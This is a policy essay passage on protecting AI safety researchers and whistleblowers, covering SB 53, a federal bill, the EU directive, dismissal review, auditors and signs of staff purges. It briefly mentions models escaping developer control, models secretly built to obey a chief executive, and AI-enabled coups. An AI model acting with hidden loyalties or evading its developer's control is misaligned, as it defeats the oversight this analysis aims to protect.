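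A right of appeal protects employees only if the body that hears appeals is independent and able to decide cases. For several months in 2025 the Merit Systems Protection Board had too few members to decide cases, partly because Trump had removed one of them. Another OPM rule would let OPM declare current employees unsuitable, order their removal and then hear their appeals in place of the board. AFGE and three other unions sued over the rule in August 2026.

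### Employment at will

Most private employees in the United States work at will, which means either side can end the job at any time, for any legal reason or none. OpenAI therefore did not need to prove misconduct to fire three safety researchers in October 2026. An employee who challenges a dismissal normally has to show that the employer had an illegal motive, such as racial discrimination or retaliation for reporting a crime.

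California bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities or affiliations, which makes open ideological vetting risky. Employers there also can't enforce most agreements that stop employees from working for a competitor, and this protects their ability to take other jobs.

Federal labor law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, even if they have no union. It doesn't cover supervisors, and it is much less likely to protect a walkout over how a customer uses a model. The refusals that would matter most for AI are mostly over how customers use models.

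### Whistleblower laws for AI staff

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the most specific protection. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and killing someone (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. An engineer outside safety work who discovers a falsified test has to rely on an older state law that protects reports of illegal conduct.

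The danger must also be very large. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also be helping to make weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A model secretly built to obey the chief executive might be doing none of these, since a person is directing it. An employee who reported it would have a stronger claim to protection if the secret loyalty also violated the company's published safety framework, because the law separately protects reports of such violations.

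Luskin (2025) still credits SB 53 with giving employees a secure reporting channel and making companies tell them their rights, in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. Large developers must accept anonymous reports, update the sender every month and pass the reports to directors every quarter, though they may withhold a report from any director or officer accused in it.

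In May 2025, a bipartisan group of senators introduced a broader federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025). Campaigners were still urging Congress to strengthen and pass it in August 2026. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by supporters of the bill, describes its weak points. An employee would have to show both a danger and a "failure to appropriately respond" to it, so a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. The bill also does not expressly protect someone who refuses an order they reasonably believe is illegal.

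A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. The directive is the broadest of the three, but most frontier AI research happens in the United States. A researcher in San Francisco can report a breach to the European Commission, but would probably have to fight a dismissal under American law.

| | California's SB 53 | Federal bill | EU directive |
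|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees responsible for the most serious safety risks | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Also job applicants and suppliers' staff |
| About what | Catastrophic danger, or breaches of the law's safety and transparency rules | Specific danger to safety, health or national security, or breaches of federal law | Breaches of the AI Act and many other EU laws |
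| To whom | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Regulators, police, Congress, managers | Employer, authorities, and in some cases the public |
| Burden of proof | Employer's, once the employee shows the report contributed | Same | Employer's, once the employee shows a report and a later harm |
| Remedy | Court order, legal fees, other state remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | Set by each country, with temporary relief |

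Double back pay may not cover a researcher's losses, because salary can be the smaller part of their income. Someone who earns $500,000 a year and wins after two years would get $2 million plus interest. If they also lost $3 million in unvested shares, they could still be worse off, because courts have not settled whether such shares count as back pay. The copy of the House bill on congress.wiki gives people up to six years to sue, or three from when they learned the facts if that is later, with a limit of ten. The long deadline helps people seek compensation, but it won't return anyone to their job in time to object to a particular release.

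### When the stated reason is mishandled information

Employees don't lose protection under these laws just because the company says they mishandled information, but each law protects only certain disclosures. SB 53 doesn't cover disclosures to private groups, so an employee fired for talking to an outside evaluator would usually lose at this first step, whatever the company's real motive.

SB 53 gives much stronger protection to an employee who did make a protected report. Once they show that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. Suppose 40 employees broke the same rule about sensitive files. Five of them had reported a danger, and the company fired four of those five but only two of the other 35. The company would struggle to prove that the reports made no difference, though it would probably win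 if it had fired all 40.

The employee needs the company's records to make that comparison, but they may be gone. AFGE reports that in September 2026 a federal judge sanctioned the government because officials had deleted Signal messages about staff cuts at its disaster agency. The judge will assume that the lost messages would have hurt the government's case. Courts can apply similar rules to employees, so whistleblowers who use disappearing messages also take a risk.

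SB 53 also lets a court issue a temporary order while the case continues, and requires it to consider whether the dismissal is frightening other staff. But the order can't stop the company from firing someone for unrelated conduct, so the two sides would probably argue from the start over whether the mishandling was unrelated. SB 53 lacks a clause like the EU directive's, which generally protects people from liability for how they got information unless they committed a crime to get it.

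Timing is often the only evidence of an employer's motive. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and said the firing was unrelated to her objections. Gitau and colleagues propose that courts presume retaliation when an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a report, unless the employer proves otherwise. This would have helped someone in her position if her objections counted as a protected report. It would also give an employee who expects to be fired for poor work a reason to file a complaint first.

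### Independent decisions on access and dismissal

A security clearance is easy to withdraw partly because the agency that withdraws it also controls most of the appeal, and courts following *Egan* rarely examine the reasons. Congress could give the final decision to judges who hold clearances and don't work for the agency. Officials reasonably object that a judge who wrongly restores a spy's access could do enormous harm. The judges could address this objection by leaving the suspension in place while they decide, with the employee on full pay. They would then have to decide much faster than the court did in Zaid's case.

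A company could require a second body to agree before it dismisses anyone who works on safety. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, already recommends that a bank get its board's approval before removing its chief risk officer, disclose the removal publicly, and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. In Germany, an employer needs the consent of the other representatives or of a court to fire an elected staff representative for serious misconduct.

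Under such a rule, a company that suspected theft could still cut off the person's access within minutes, but it would have to wait before making the dismissal final. OpenAI could still have walked Korbak out of the building, but somebody outside the chain of command would have had to read the evidence. The rule offers little protection if the chief executive chose the people on the second body. It can also backfire, since safety staff who are nearly impossible to fire may keep their jobs even when they do them badly, and managers may respond by hiring fewer of them.

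### Publishing who leaves and why

AI companies could publish how many people leave each year, by type of work and seniority, and how many of them the company dismissed. If 50 people work on safety and an average of 10% of the company's researchers leave each year, about five of the 50 should leave. By chance alone, eight or more would leave in about one year in eight, so eight departures mean very little. Twelve or more would leave by chance about once in 300 years.

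The stated reasons for departures would be less reliable than the number of departures. Companies would label many departures as personal, and people who hope for a reference or a share sale might go along with that label. An outside body that interviewed people a few months after they left, and published only totals, would probably learn more. Even honest figures would not show whether people left because of fear, boredom or a better offer, so they would mainly help investigators decide where to look.

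### One project or several

Researchers who can work for a rival are harder to frighten or silence. Plans for a single government project, such as Aschenbrenner's and Gladstone's, would remove that option in exchange for better security. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends avoiding centralization unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If a government builds a single project, Forethought wants it designed from the start so that no small group can use it to seize power.

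Weaker security is the main drawback of having several projects. If each of five projects has a 10% chance of losing its model weights to a spy in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). A single project might not be much safer than each of the five, but spies would have only one target. Several projects may also race each other and cut corners. If one project is far ahead, the others protect employees less than their number suggests, because a researcher who leaves that project can no longer affect the most capable system.

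Congress could reproduce some of the benefits in a centralized project by giving several bodies their own access to its systems, requiring two officials from different branches of government to approve the most dangerous uses, and guaranteeing researchers the right to resign and work elsewhere. That right conflicts with the "reduced freedom to leave" that Aschenbrenner expects, so the project's security staff would probably resist it.

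### Outside auditors

In September 2026, Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Depending on the contract, that could mean reading internal documents, testing models before release and talking to staff without a manager in the room. Auditors with that access could still report a problem after the employees who would have noticed it had left or been replaced by AI systems. This makes them one of the few safeguards against both dismissing staff and replacing them with AI. Forethought also wants independent groups to examine models for secret loyalties, which ordinary product tests would probably miss.

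The promise was voluntary, but the pressure on companies is growing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Three bills in Congress would go further by creating a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Constantin reported that the twenty House Democrats, in their October letter to Altman, also asked him to keep OpenAI's model pause in place until independent oversight exists. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that the firings that month show the danger of letting companies do so. Koch campaigns for AI whistleblowers, but his point doesn't depend on who was right about the firings, since outsiders had no way to check.

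Auditors whom a company hires and pays have a reason to please it. If they expect to lose the contract after a harsh report, they face much the same pressure as a researcher with unvested shares. A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors or fixing their contracts for several years. The company can also limit what auditors see, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's best evidence.

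Auditors need protection too. Gitau and colleagues point out that evaluators often work with a developer through an unpaid partnership, so the federal bill would not count them as the developer's employees or contractors. Experience with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law against corporate fraud, suggests that such gaps matter. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the person worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company. Employees also need a clear rule on what they may tell auditors, as the three researchers fired by OpenAI requested.

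### Warning signs

Outsiders seldom see a leader's motives, but they can watch for changes in how an organization treats its staff. Each of these changes can also have an innocent cause.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What would help to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring or vetting criteria shift from conduct to opinion | The job now involves judgments about policy | Whether the same questions go to people whose jobs don't |
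| Dismissals cluster among dissenters | Chance, or dissenters handle more sensitive material | What happened to others who did the same thing |
| Someone loses access without explanation | An investigation that publicity would spoil | Whether an independent reviewer gets the reasons within weeks |
| A stricter secrecy rule follows a dispute | The dispute exposed a real gap | Whether staff can still talk to regulators and auditors |
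| The company automates safety checks before other work | Those checks are repetitive and easy to automate | Whether a person can still stop a release |
| Members of an oversight body leave early | Ordinary turnover | Who chose their successors |

Clusters of departures can easily arise by chance. If each person has a 10% chance of leaving in a year, a team of six has a 1.6% chance of losing three or more. But in a company with 30 such teams, there is a 38% chance that at least one will, and journalists will notice if it is a safety team.

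Several signs together are stronger evidence than one, but they may seem stronger than they are because they can share a cause. A real spy could lead a company to suspend people without explanation, tighten its secrecy rules and fire a few employees, all in the same month. Signs that a spy scare would not produce, such as new questions about employees' politics, are more worrying, as are changes that outlast the emergency.

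### If the leadership removes the protections first

A leader determined to reshape the staff has a reason to remove these rules first. How easily the leader can do that depends on who controls each rule.

| Protection | Tool it blocks | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on political tests for government jobs | Ideological vetting | Higher courts |
| Civil-service tenure | Purges | The president for policy jobs, Congress for all |
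| Clearance appeals | Withdrawal of access | The president, or the agency head in a single case |
| Whistleblower laws | Dismissals and threats after a report | The legislature that passed them |
| Consent of a second body | Purges of safety staff | The company's board, unless a law requires it |
| Published departure figures | Quiet removals | Management, unless a law requires them |
| Several projects | Making staff depend on one employer | A government that merges them |
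| Outside auditors | Replacing the staff who would report problems | The company, unless a law requires them |

The objection is strongest against promises that a company makes to itself, since a chief executive with a friendly board could cancel them quickly. It is weaker against laws. Trump wanted Schedule Policy/Career from his first day back in office and had a legal route to it, but he took more than 16 months to move the first large group of posts. The law didn't stop him, but the delay gave opponents time to sue and officials time to look for other jobs.

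Delay is useful partly because it warns people while they can still act. By Sudduth's logic, employees who expect to lose their protections have good reason to resist beforehand. A leader who understands this may leave the protections alone or weaken them in small steps that nobody thinks are worth fighting. Requiring public notice before a change takes effect makes these small steps easier to see.

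A president and a chief executive who worked together could reshape a staff around loyalty much more easily. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, and Congress could override it entirely. The law's definition of catastrophic risk already excludes lawful federal activity. In a government-run project, the same government would write the secrecy rules, run the clearances and employ the researchers, so protections would have to come from Congress and the courts.

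But many leaders are not determined at the start. If a rule had required Forethought's fictional Dr. Reeves to explain each step to an outsider, he might have changed course early on, when he still thought of himself as a responsible manager.

A leader may also be able to shrink the staff through resignations and automation without removing any employment protections, because none of these rules requires an employer to fill an empty post. The useful safeguards against this are auditors who keep their access as the staff shrinks and rules that require several people to approve the most dangerous actions.
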